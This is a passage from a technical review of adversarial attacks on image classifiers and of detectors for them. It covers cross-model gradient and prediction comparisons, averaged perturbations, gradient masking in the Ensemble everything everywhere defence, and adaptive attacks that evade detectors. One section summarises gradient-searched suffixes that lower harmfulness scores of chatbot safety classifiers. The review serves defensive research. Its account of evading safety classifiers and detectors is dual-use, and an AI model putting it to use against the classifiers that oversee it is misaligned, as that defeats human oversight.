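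Adam and colleagues also attacked the classifier and detector together, using a version of LeNet with randomly switched autoencoders. The Carlini–Wagner attack fooled this classifier on 70.2% of images, and the detector flagged about 66%. They subtract a detection rate from the success rate and conclude that less than 7% of the images fooled both. The subtraction is valid only if every flagged image had fooled the classifier. If the detector flagged successful and failed attacks equally often, about 24% of the images would have fooled both.

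For future detectors, Adam and colleagues suggest training a second LeNet to make the same predictions as the first but with perpendicular gradients. Training would use the gradients, but the detector would still compare only the models' predictions. They didn't test this.

### Students that imitate a teacher

A defender can compare hidden features, as well as labels and class probabilities, without a backward pass. Rojas (2025) does this in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis from Leiden University. Features from separately trained networks have no common axes, but here ten small "student" networks learn, from clean images only, to reproduce the features of a "teacher", a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the classifier under attack.

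At each location in the image, the detector computes two numbers: e, the average squared distance between the students' features and the teacher's, and v, the variance among the students. It standardises both using clean images and adds them:

score = (e − e_mean) / e_sd + (v − v_mean) / v_sd.

The image's score is the average over all locations. It should be high when the students fail to imitate the teacher or when they disagree with each other.

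Rojas scores each detector only on the part of the ROC curve where it flags at most 20% of clean images. The area under that part can't exceed 0.2, and guessing gives 0.02. The table shows results for 20-step PGD attacks with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The Mahalanobis detector looks for unusual hidden features in one classifier.

| Data | Classifier's accuracy under attack | Students | Mahalanobis |
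|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| SVHN | 3.4% | 0.185 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 0.087 | 0.167 |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 0.023 | 0.154 |

On MNIST, the student models detect nearly every attack, although the classifier still classifies 99.1% of the images correctly. On ImageNet, the attack fools the classifier every time, and the detector does little better than guessing. The score therefore seems to depend more on how unusual the altered image is for the student models than on whether the attack worked. Rojas suggests that larger student models might do better on varied photographs, but didn't have the computing power to test this.

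### Which pairs of models disagree

The clearest evidence about which comparisons reveal an attack on one model in a group comes from text, not images. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied models that score how harmful a chatbot prompt is. The attack, greedy coordinate gradient, uses gradients to search for a string of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that lowers the score when added to a harmful prompt.

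Leong attacked a classifier called DeBERTa on 100 prompts, and 49 of them ended up with a score on the safe side of the threshold. Three other classifiers served as "canaries". A canary flagged a prompt if its score differed from DeBERTa's by more than it did on 95% of clean prompts. Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 attacked prompts (75.5%), but only 6 (12.2%) when the same prompts had random suffixes of the same length. Text-Moderation flagged 46 of the 49 attacks. Flagging a prompt if either of these two canaries did caught 48, but this also raises the false-positive rate, which Leong didn't correct for.

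The comparison with random suffixes is less informative than it looks because Leong kept only the attacks that left DeBERTa with a safe score but didn't filter the random suffixes this way. The gap between 37 and 6 shows that strange text alone rarely makes the models disagree. It doesn't show that disagreement reveals anything beyond the fact that one model was fooled.

Leong then compared optimised and random suffixes for all six pairs of classifiers. The difference was significant for the three pairs that included DeBERTa, but not for the other three, which had p-values of 0.32, 0.72 and 0.86. The test used too few prompts to rule out a signal in the pairs without DeBERTa, but any signal there was much weaker.

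The pair result matters for any cross-model test, whether it compares predictions or gradients. Five models form ten pairs, and only four of those pairs include the attacked model. If the other six carry no signal, averaging disagreement over all ten reduces the signal to 40% of its strength. Testing each model in turn against the rest avoids this dilution and could also identify the attacked model.

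The pairs without the attacked model are also a control for the gradient test. If an attack on model A changes the cosine between B's and C's gradients as much as it changes the cosine between A's gradient and either of theirs, the test is probably responding to something general about the altered picture, such as added noise. A random perturbation of the same size would be another control.

The detection rates may not carry over to images. In a separate test, none of 50 suffixes that fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard, so the canary was usually still right. Image attacks often transfer between models, and sometimes most of them do. The target and another image model can therefore agree because the attack fools both, and two models that aren't the target can disagree because it fools only one of them.

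### When the attack fools both models

Two fooled models don't always make the same mistake. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compared two kinds of model on driving photographs. An object detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model marks its exact outline. Two detections match if they have the same label and their areas overlap enough. Each model has a share of detections that match, and the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.60 and 0.75 and the score is 0.67.

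Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models against 40-step PGD with a budget of 16/255, aimed at one model in each pair. The ROC AUC was above 85% for every pair and above 95% for most. The best pairs reached 99.9% and had similar architectures, even though attacks transferred easily between them. In one such pair, an attack on the object detector reduced the segmentation model's average precision from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models' outputs still differed in the number, labels and sizes of objects.

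A single-label classifier gives much less opportunity for this. Two fooled classifiers may still choose different wrong labels, as LeNet and the triplet network usually did, but a targeted attack that transfers makes both choose the same wrong label. Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the advice to pick a very different second model. Leong similarly found the largest average disagreement between two classifiers from the same family, although four models are too few to determine how much architecture matters.

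Some attacks may even make a model more certain about an adversarial image than about a clean one. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tests uncertainty scores on PGD images under this assumption, but cautions that the results don't provide a defence, because they rely on knowing that the attack made the model very confident. Without that knowledge, a defender wouldn't know whether to flag unusually high or low uncertainty.

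### Do gradients and predictions carry the same information?

The gradient cosine can itself be defined through predictions. *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models* (2019) considers two models' outputs, f and g, and adds the same tiny random noise to the picture for both. As the noise shrinks, the correlation between the changes in f and g approaches

cos(∇f, ∇g).

Comparing predictions shows whether two models classify a picture the same way, while the gradient cosine shows whether their outputs respond similarly to small changes in the picture. Separately trained classifiers usually give a clean picture the same label, even though their gradients are often nearly perpendicular.

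A defender could estimate the cosine between the two models' input gradients from forward passes alone by giving both models many noisy copies of the picture. But with 100 copies and a true cosine of 0.26, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09. A single backward pass through each model takes less compute and is more accurate.

*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* found a link across images between similar saliency maps and agreeing predictions on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. It measured agreement as the number of members that shared the ensemble's prediction. If each member's map refers to its own predicted class, part of the link is automatic, because members that disagree have maps for different classes.

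The same work then trained ensembles with a penalty on map similarity. Their maps became less similar than those of any other ensemble it compared, but their predictions disagreed about as often as before:

| Data | Pairwise disagreement, ordinary ensemble | Pairwise disagreement, map penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.37% | 4.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.81% | 21.00% |
| ImageNet | 4.37% | 4.36% |

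The maps can therefore change a good deal while the rate of disagreement stays almost the same, so the two signals aren't fully redundant. These measurements didn't use attacked images, so they don't show whether the extra information helps to detect attacks. They also used GradCAM maps rather than plain input gradients. The link to agreement could be weaker for input gradients, either because they carry more independent information or because they are noisier.

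### The comparison that would settle it

An experiment to decide between the two tests would run both on the same models, clean images and attacks, with thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate. The attacks should include some built on the tested model, some on a surrogate outside the group and some on all the models together. Only attacks that fool the tested model should count. It would also help to report how many attacks each test catches that the other misses, because a gradient test with a lower detection rate could still be useful alongside the prediction test.

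A fair comparison also gives both methods the same compute. A defender with enough compute to compare the gradients of five models could instead compare the predictions of ten. A gradient test that beats a prediction test using five models, but not one using ten, would have little practical value.

The experiment wouldn't need to be large. About 10,000 clean images, separate from those used to set the thresholds, would be enough to check a 1% false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If 10% of the attacks are caught only by the gradient test and another 5% only by the prediction test, roughly 460 successful attacks would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

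Nobody seems to have published this comparison. *PASA* (2024) comes close in using both kinds of signal, but within one model. It adds noise to an image and measures how much the prediction and the feature attribution (a saliency map) change.

*How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (Igoe, Chung et al., 2022) tested whether gradients are necessary for a related task, recognising inputs unlike the training data. It also used single models, and found that the success of gradient-based methods didn't depend on the gradients themselves. A method without gradients performed better and took less compute. This result may not hold for adversarial images, but an experiment would still need to test the models' predictions as well as their gradients to show that the gradients were responsible for a high detection rate.

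## What averaged gradients and perturbations look like

The gradient cosine measures how closely the tested model's gradient matches the average gradient of the reference models, but not what that average contains. A single network's input gradient usually looks like noise to a person, while averages over many networks can contain recognisable shapes. Some researchers see such shapes as a sign that a model is hard to attack, so a defender might trust an ensemble because its gradients contain them.

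### Averaging over 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged finished perturbations instead of gradients. For a picture x, they computed

V(x) = (1 / mn) Σ_i Σ_j V_i(x + N_ij),

where V_i is the perturbation that an attack builds against network i, N_ij is weak random noise, m is the number of networks and n is the number of noisy copies of the picture. The main experiment used 270 ImageNet networks of many architectures and ten noisy copies, so each average combined 2,700 perturbations. It covered 200 pictures from 20 classes.

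They expected averaging to cancel the noise particular to each network. They also expected it to combine features from different networks, because each network has learned only some of the features that identify a class, and an attack on that network alters only those.

For a picture of a shark, the perturbation from one network looked like noise, while the average showed the shark's outline. Menn and colleagues then showed people the averaged perturbations from iterative FGSM and asked them to pick each picture's class from the list of 20. Twelve people judged each quarter of the images. After the researchers dropped the best and worst scores in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

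The people didn't see any single-network perturbations, but VGG-16, a network left out of the averaging, classified both single-network and averaged ones. The table shows how often it named the original picture's class.

| Attack | Perturbation from one network | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 5.5% | 56.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| DeepFool | 5.0% | 38.0% |

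To prepare the images, the researchers reversed the sign of each perturbation and rescaled its brightness and contrast. They also let altered pixel values leave the valid range, because clipping alone would have made the perturbation resemble the original picture. When values are clipped, an attack can't brighten a pixel that is already white, so the perturbation contains a faint negative of the picture.

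Similar outlines appeared with two attacks that search by trial and error without computing gradients. One of them, the Square attack, took about 27,000 perturbations per picture, so this part of the study covered only 40 pictures for that attack and 10 for the other.

### Faint negatives and added features

Untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, mostly produced what Menn and colleagues call a masking effect. The averaged perturbation resembles a negative of the object, so adding it to the picture lowers the contrast of the features that identify the class. A linear classifier couldn't produce the outline of a particular shark, because its score gradients are the same for every picture. The networks' gradients must therefore change from picture to picture, and these changes must be partly shared across networks.

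Targeted attacks mostly produced a generation effect, which adds features of the target class. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. A hen with the target "cock" got a larger and redder crest. These effects were subtler, and Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes to show them. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, and the perturbations differ between networks, so the added features tend to cancel in the average.

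The averages were also strong attacks. Menn and colleagues changed every pixel value by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, in the direction of the perturbation's sign, and tested four networks that hadn't contributed to the average. The table gives these networks' accuracy for iterative FGSM.

| Network tested | Clean | Random changes | Perturbation from ResNet-50 | Average over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
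| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 16.5% |

The perturbation built on ResNet-50 fooled that network every time but left the others fairly accurate. The averaged perturbation was slightly weaker against ResNet-50 and far stronger against the other networks. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one network and keeps the patterns that work on many, which are also the ones people can recognise. A perturbation with recognisable patterns can therefore be more effective against an ensemble than one that looks like noise.

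It is less certain that the recognisable shapes themselves cause the errors. Menn and colleagues split each averaged perturbation into the part on the object and the part on the background. Changing only the object, which covered about 45% of the image area, cut average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Changing only the background cut it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. Changes to the object therefore matter more, but the test counts everything inside the outline as "human-identifiable", including any remaining noise. A uniform loss of contrast of about 2% would barely affect most classifiers, so the resemblance to a negative can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

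### Cosines between attacks

Averaging also made the perturbations from different attacks more alike. For each picture, Menn and colleagues computed the cosine between the perturbations from two attacks, using only the pixels on the object. When the attacks used a single ResNet-50, the mean cosines ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. After averaging over 270 networks and the noisy copies, they ranged from 0.43 to 0.64. Without the noisy copies, the range was 0.40 to 0.58, so most of the increase came from using many networks.

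These figures can't serve as a baseline for the gradient test, because each comparison is between perturbations from two different attacks on the same networks. The single-network figures do suggest that attacks may be hard to recognise by the direction of the perturbation, since two attacks on the same network typically produced perturbations 72 to 83 degrees apart.

The cosines between the averages are lower than noise alone would explain. If all the attacks shared one direction for a picture and each network added independent noise, two averages over 270 networks would have an expected cosine of 0.96, even if the shared part were only 0.3 times as long as the noise. The highest measured value was 0.64, so the attacks probably alter somewhat different features. Another possible reason is that Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool make larger changes for networks that are harder to fool, which would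 let a few networks dominate the average.

### Gradients that highlight the wrong pixels

A shape that people recognise in a gradient needn't be what the network uses to classify the picture. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest gradient entries are the most useful for classification. They ranked each picture's pixels by the size of the gradient, then made one dataset that kept only the top k% and another that kept only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. They trained a new network on each dataset and computed

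DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

The score should be positive if large gradient entries mark useful pixels, and a random ranking scores zero on average. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning the pixels with the smallest gradient entries were more useful than those with the largest. Simpler networks did better on house numbers, but on Fashion-MNIST they were mostly no better than a random ranking. Networks trained on adversarial images had positive scores on all four datasets, and training with a larger attack budget raised the scores further.

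Nobody knows for certain which pixels a network relies on in real photographs, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they did know. Each picture consists of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Standard networks classified 99.99% of these pictures correctly, and blanking out the square pattern almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the gradients of these networks highlighted both blocks. The gradients of networks trained on adversarial images highlighted only the digit.

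When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They explain this by "feature leakage", where the gradient for one picture also highlights places where useful features appear in other pictures. They proved that leakage can happen in a simplified version of the dataset, where each picture is made of d blocks and the class signal is in one of the first d/2. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large in all d/2 blocks that could contain the signal and zero in the rest.

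A defender who averages gradients over networks trained on the same pictures wouldn't remove leakage, because it comes from the training data and not from the random seed. Suppose a picture has ten one-pixel blocks, the signal can appear in five of them, and two standard networks give equal weight to those five. Their gradients have a cosine of 1, although neither shows where the signal is in this picture. A robust network whose gradient marks only the correct pixel would have a cosine of 0.45 with either of them. A high gradient cosine therefore shows that two models respond to the same pixels, but those pixels may not contain the object.

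### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Training a network to resist attacks often makes its gradients easier to read. Ross and Doshi-Velez did this by penalising the length of the input gradient, using the loss

J(x, y) + λ ‖∇J(x, y)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradients looked smoother and made more sense as explanations than those of ordinary networks. The penalised networks also resisted FGSM images built on other networks, but they seemed vulnerable to attacks built on themselves. Images that fooled them fooled all the other networks about equally well, as the readable averages later did in the experiments of Menn and colleagues.

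Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people to label adversarial images. On MNIST, 16.4% of the images built on the penalised network looked most like the attacker's target digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. On house numbers the gap was smaller, at 46.3% compared with 40.0%. These percentages are consistent with only about 50 to 60 judgements per network, so the study can't establish much. The MNIST result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the attack keeps changing pixels until it succeeds or reaches a generous limit. A network that is harder to fool therefore gets more heavily altered images, which are more likely to resemble the target.

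Researchers call gradients that make sense to people "perceptually aligned". In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them both in networks trained on adversarial images and in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes them to robustness off the data manifold, the set of natural images. If changes that lead away from natural images barely affect a model's output, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, where changes look natural. The paper distinguishes weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so more robustness doesn't always improve gradients.

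The evidence so far concerns whether robustness leads to readable gradients. The best evidence for the reverse comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), who trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* These classifiers became substantially more robust, and better alignment went with more robustness. This is a good reason to use alignment as a training goal, but a defender can't infer robustness from readable gradients produced in some other way, such as by averaging. The readable averages of Menn and colleagues came from 270 networks, and the four networks tested against those averages were easy to fool.

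### An ensemble with readable attacks

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases a defence on this inference. Its "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" is that a model is robust if attacks on it typically make changes that people can interpret. The defence turns one network into an ensemble in two steps.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's method makes copies of the picture at several resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across for CIFAR), adds noise, small random shifts and slight changes of contrast and colour, and feeds all the copies to the network together. It also adds a small classifier to each intermediate layer and treats the layers as an ensemble. They found that after an attack on the final layer, most earlier layers still recognised the original class. They point out that this disagreement could be used to detect altered pictures, but they mainly use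 it to make the combined prediction harder to change.

They combine the members' logits with a procedure called CrossMax:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit.
2. From the results for each class, subtract the highest value that any member gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median over the members, or the third-highest value when the members are layers of one network.

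Suppose three members give "cat" and "dog" the logits (4, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 30), and an attack has fooled only the third. Averaging the logits gives 3 for "cat" and 10 for "dog", so the attack succeeds. CrossMax gives 0 for "cat" and −4 for "dog", so the prediction stays correct.

The same example shows why the gradient can mislead an attacker. The "cat" score stays at 0 under any small change, because the first step subtracts each member's top logit from itself. The "dog" score depends only on the first member. The ensemble's gradient therefore comes from only one of the three members, and it switches to another member when their order changes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching to make attacks harder, but it can also cause gradient masking, which they considered very unlikely.

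A combination of three such self-ensembles had reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, without training on adversarial images. The best published defence on CIFAR-100 at the time reached 42.67%. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points.

The attacks changed images in ways that were easy to interpret. With a budget of 128/255, an attack on a pear with the target "apple" added an edge that divided the pear into two apples. An elephant with the target "dinosaur" turned green and spiky. Starting from a plain grey image, the attack produced recognisable pictures of the target class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced noise.

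Other experiments in the same paper suggest that this readability may instead come from using multiple resolutions, noise and random shifts in the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers together, writing the perturbation as a sum of images at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and adding noise and random shifts at each step. The results looked like the target classes, and GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced recognised all eight they were shown. When they attacked CLIP with one fixed target text, a plain attack produced a pattern that looked like noise, but adding random noise, shifts and multiple resolutions to the attack produced recognisable buildings.

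CLIP didn't change between these attacks, so its robustness can't explain the difference. The defended network applies noise, shifts and several resolutions to every image, so even a plain attack on it gets much of the same smoothing. Readable perturbations show that models share features with one another and, to some extent, with people. Whether an ensemble is safe depends on how large a perturbation an attacker needs, which readability doesn't show.

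### The re-evaluation and the reply

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked the defence with methods adapted to it and found that gradient masking accounted for most of its apparent robustness. In their corrected results, accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100 and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The 62% is lower than the original 72%, presumably because they attacked a smaller demonstration version. They conclude that perceptually aligned gradients aren't a trustworthy sign of robustness.

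The first version of the re-evaluation, from November 2024, reported accuracies close to zero, but a bug made these wrong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found it. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited changes to 8/255 in each, but it measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so they could add up to 160/255. When Fort reran the code, the total reached 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four. The researchers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

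Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence, with all 54 layers of a ResNet-152 as ensemble members. With the budget properly enforced, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is only an upper limit. This doesn't contradict the corrected 14%, which is for a different model.

His other objection is about what should count as a successful attack. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images within the 8/255 budget, along with a short list of possible classes. The audience mostly agreed with the model, seeing a road instead of the original house and a mountain instead of the original sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer isn't clearly a mistake. But we can't tell how often this happens from two chosen images and a short list of answers, and CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels across, so many are hard to recognise even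 unaltered. To find out, researchers would need to show people a random sample of the successful attacks, mixed with the unaltered originals, and let them choose from all 100 classes.

The original AutoAttack result was misleading because AutoAttack can overstate robustness, a problem that also affects other defences. Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small trainable network in front of a frozen classifier and combined several such models into a randomized ensemble. With a classifier already trained on adversarial images, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget. They built the ensemble to expose AutoAttack's weaknesses, not as a new defence. DRIFT has a similar design, so its reported accuracies may also be too high.

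## When the attacker knows about the detector

To get past a system with a detector, an attacker must find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. An attacker who doesn't know about the detector tries only to fool the classifier, so the attack tests the detector only on whichever image it happens to find. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image can take up to 17 levels, which allows about 10^3,780 images, and an ordinary attack tries perhaps a few hundred of them. A detector that flags the image where the attack stops may miss many others that fool the classifier just as well.

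A fair score has to measure whether an attack both fools the classifier and evades the detector. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa et al., 2025) starts from pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and counts an attack as successful only if the altered picture gets a wrong label and raises no alarm. The system's robust accuracy is the share of pictures on which the attack fails. If an attack fools the classifier on 60% of pictures and 70% of those pass the detector, the attack succeeds on 42% of pictures and robust accuracy is 58%. An attack that left every picture unchanged would rarely raise an alarm, but would never succeed.

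### Combining weak defences

An informed attacker can sometimes defeat several defences at once. He, Wei and colleagues tested three combinations of defences on samples of 100 pictures in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), and defeated all three with small changes to the pictures.

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions for a picture, a smoothed copy and a copy with fewer colours. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector succeeded on every picture. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals, so on average the detector rated them as less suspicious than the originals. Defeating the combined check also took a smaller change (an average Euclidean length of 0.601) than defeating colour reduction alone (0.945). But an image that passes the combined check will nearly always fool the classifier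 on the reduced-colour copy too, so the attack on colour reduction alone can't have found the smallest change, and its result overstates how strong that defence is.

The next combination joined a general digit classifier with specialists for subsets of the classes. An attacker who wanted all the relevant models to agree confidently on a wrong digit had to change the image only 6% more than one who wanted to fool a single classifier with similar confidence.

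The last combination joined three unrelated CIFAR-10 detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did. This increased the average change an attacker needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which is less than one grey level per pixel value when spread evenly over the image. Attacks also carried over between detectors. Of the images built to evade a detector that uses a network's inner layers, 51% also evaded one that uses the pixels, and 92% evaded one that measures how unusual the final features are.

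### The two scores in A Few Large Shifts

Yun and colleagues propose a detector that looks for inconsistencies between the layers of one classifier. They compared clean pictures with altered versions and tracked how the difference grew from layer to layer. In 87.5% of attacked pictures, the difference grew at some layer by more than the limit set from harmless changes such as cropping and flipping. Only 3.6% of harmlessly altered pictures exceeded that limit.

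A defender sees only one version of a picture, so the detector uses two indirect scores. Recovery testing (RT) trains small networks on clean pictures to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from the last hidden layer. The score is

RT = (log n − H) · log ē,

where n is the number of reconstructed layers, ē is the average squared error and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor is zero if all layers have the same error, and it grows as the errors concentrate in a few layers.

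Logit-layer testing (LT) applies a few transformations to the picture. These are trained on clean pictures to keep the predictions for those pictures stable. LT measures how far the prediction moves compared with how far the hidden features move, and gives more weight to uncertain predictions.

The combined score, RLT, ranks each result among clean pictures, converts the rank to a value on a standard normal scale, and adds the squares:

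RLT = RT_norm² + LT_norm².

Because of the squares, unusually low scores count as suspicious too, so an informed attacker has to bring both scores near the middle of the range for clean images.

The combined score works well against attacks that target only the classifier. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the score's ROC AUC was 99.85% for FGSM, 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for the Square attack. On ImageNet, it ranged from 91.19% for Carlini–Wagner to 99.99% for PGD.

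The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under other attacks, at two false-positive rates. Orthogonal-PGD is an existing attack on detectors that does not add the loss for fooling the classifier to the loss for evading the detector. The weighted attack adds them, and its ranges cover three choices of weight.

| Attack | Budget | 5% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal-PGD | 0.01 | 75.4% | 99.6% |
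| Orthogonal-PGD | 8/255 | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| Weighted | 8/255 | 20.7–23.4% | 68.5–74.8% |
| SimBA, classifier only | 8/255 | 97.6% | 97.9% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, the weighted attack fooled the classifier and passed the detector on 77% to 79% of pictures. Allowing a much higher false-positive rate helps, but few systems would be practical if they rejected half of their clean pictures.

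Yun and colleagues check for gradient masking with SimBA, an attack that queries the classifier without using gradients. SimBA never tries to evade the detector, so it can't show whether masking in the detector's gradients weakened the other attacks. A gradient-free attack on both the classifier and the detector would be a better check.

With an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted attack rose to at least 93.3%. Much of that gain probably comes from the classifier, because the same change raised the robust accuracy of BEYOND, a rival detector, from 19.5% to 93.2% at a false-positive rate of 25%.

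### When the two aims conflict

Yun and colleagues also measured whether fooling the classifier and evading the detector call for different changes to an image. They computed the cosine between the input gradient of the attacker's classification objective and that of each detector score, using 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images from successful PGD attacks. An informed attacker wants to lower both the objective and the score, so a cosine of 1 means that the two aims coincide, and −1 means that progress on one undoes progress on the other.

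| Pair of gradients | Median, clean | Median, successful PGD | Share negative, successful PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and RT | −0.031 | −0.762 | 99.8% |
| Classifier and LT | −0.070 | 0.088 | 40.7% |
| RT and LT | 0.021 | −0.053 | 58.1% |

On attacked images, the changes that lower the RT score fastest also make the classifier less wrong. This conflict is strong and almost universal at the points where PGD stops. By then, the attack has probably raised the RT score as a side effect of raising the classifier's loss, so the fastest way to lower the score is largely to move back toward the original image. An attack designed with the detector in mind can take a different path from the start, where the median cosine is close to zero, and may never reach a point where the conflict is this strong.

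Even there, a step midway between the two downhill directions advances both aims, as it does when attacking two models at once. Only exactly opposite gradients would rule this out. To first order, the step advances each aim 0.35 times as fast as a step devoted to that aim when the cosine is −0.762, and 0.70 times as fast when it is −0.031, so the stronger conflict roughly halves the speed.

The LT score's gradient hardly conflicts with the classifier's, so if conflict protected a detector, RT should be harder to evade than LT. It was harder under the weighted attack, where robust accuracy at a 50% false-positive rate was 75.6% for RT alone and 46.5% for LT alone. Under Orthogonal-PGD the two were nearly equal, at 56.2% for RT and 55.3% for LT. Taking the stronger attack against each score reduces RT's advantage from 29 percentage points to 10. Much of RT's apparent protection therefore came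 from the weighted attack's poor handling of conflicting gradients.

Despite the large gap between −0.031 and −0.762, a defender can't use this cosine directly as a detector, because the classification gradient is computed with the correct label, which the defender doesn't know. If only two classes matter, using the predicted label instead reverses that gradient on a misclassified picture, so −0.762 becomes +0.762. The clean values also vary widely, with the middle half between −0.236 and 0.191.

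### Evading a comparison between models

An attacker can get past the cross-model test in two ways. One is to fool all the models together. This takes more than flipping an ensemble's combined prediction, which required the MORA attack to fool only three of eight members. But the earlier estimate of 1.75 times for eleven models suggests that the change to the image may not have to be much larger. The attacker's two aims, causing a misclassification and avoiding detection, also support each other here, because fooling the reference models removes the disagreement that would have revealed the attack.

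The attacker's other option is to fool only the tested model while keeping its gradient aligned with the reference gradient. If the models are linear and the gradients are computed for the same label, they stay aligned without any extra effort from the attacker, although comparing the models' predictions would still reveal the attack. The gradient test can therefore add protection mainly when the attack has also fooled the reference models and curvature has moved the cosine similarity outside the range seen on clean images.

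The attacker doesn't have to restore the cosine exactly. In the earlier invented example, where the detector caught only 16% of attacks, the flagged images have an average cosine of about 0.02. Raising that to the alarm threshold of 0.10 means reducing the angle by roughly five degrees.

Nobody seems to have measured whether turning the gradients this way makes it harder to fool the models. One could repeat Yun and colleagues' measurement with the gradient cosine in place of RT, but the cosine's derivative is itself difficult to compute.

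### Second derivatives that vanish

The gradient cosine is already made of first derivatives, so finding out how each pixel affects it takes second derivatives. If c is the cosine between the tested model's gradient g and the reference gradient h, then

∇c = H_g(ĥ − cĝ) / ‖g‖ + H_h(ĝ − cĥ) / ‖h‖.

Here ĝ and ĥ are the gradients scaled to length 1, and H_g and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives. The first term describes how the tested model's gradient turns, and the second how the reference gradient turns.

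A ReLU network is linear within each small region of image space. If g and h are gradients of class scores, both matrices of second derivatives are zero there, and so is ∇c. The gradients change only in jumps, at the boundaries between regions, where a ReLU switches on or off. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) represents ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike at zero. A derivative computed inside a region gives no information about the next jump.

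Suppose a two-pixel model has the score u + ReLU(v − 0.3), where u and v are the pixel values, and the reference gradient is (1, 1). At the image (0, 0), the model's gradient is (1, 0), and its cosine with the reference gradient is 0.71. Once v passes 0.3, the model's gradient becomes (1, 1) and the cosine jumps to 1. But the derivative of the cosine at (0, 0) is zero, which wrongly suggests that changing v has no effect.

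Researchers who study saliency maps have met the same obstacle. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on second derivatives find no interactions between inputs in ReLU networks. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) alters pictures so that their saliency maps resemble a chosen map while the network's output stays almost the same. It replaces ReLU during the search with a smooth function,

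softplus_β(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β,

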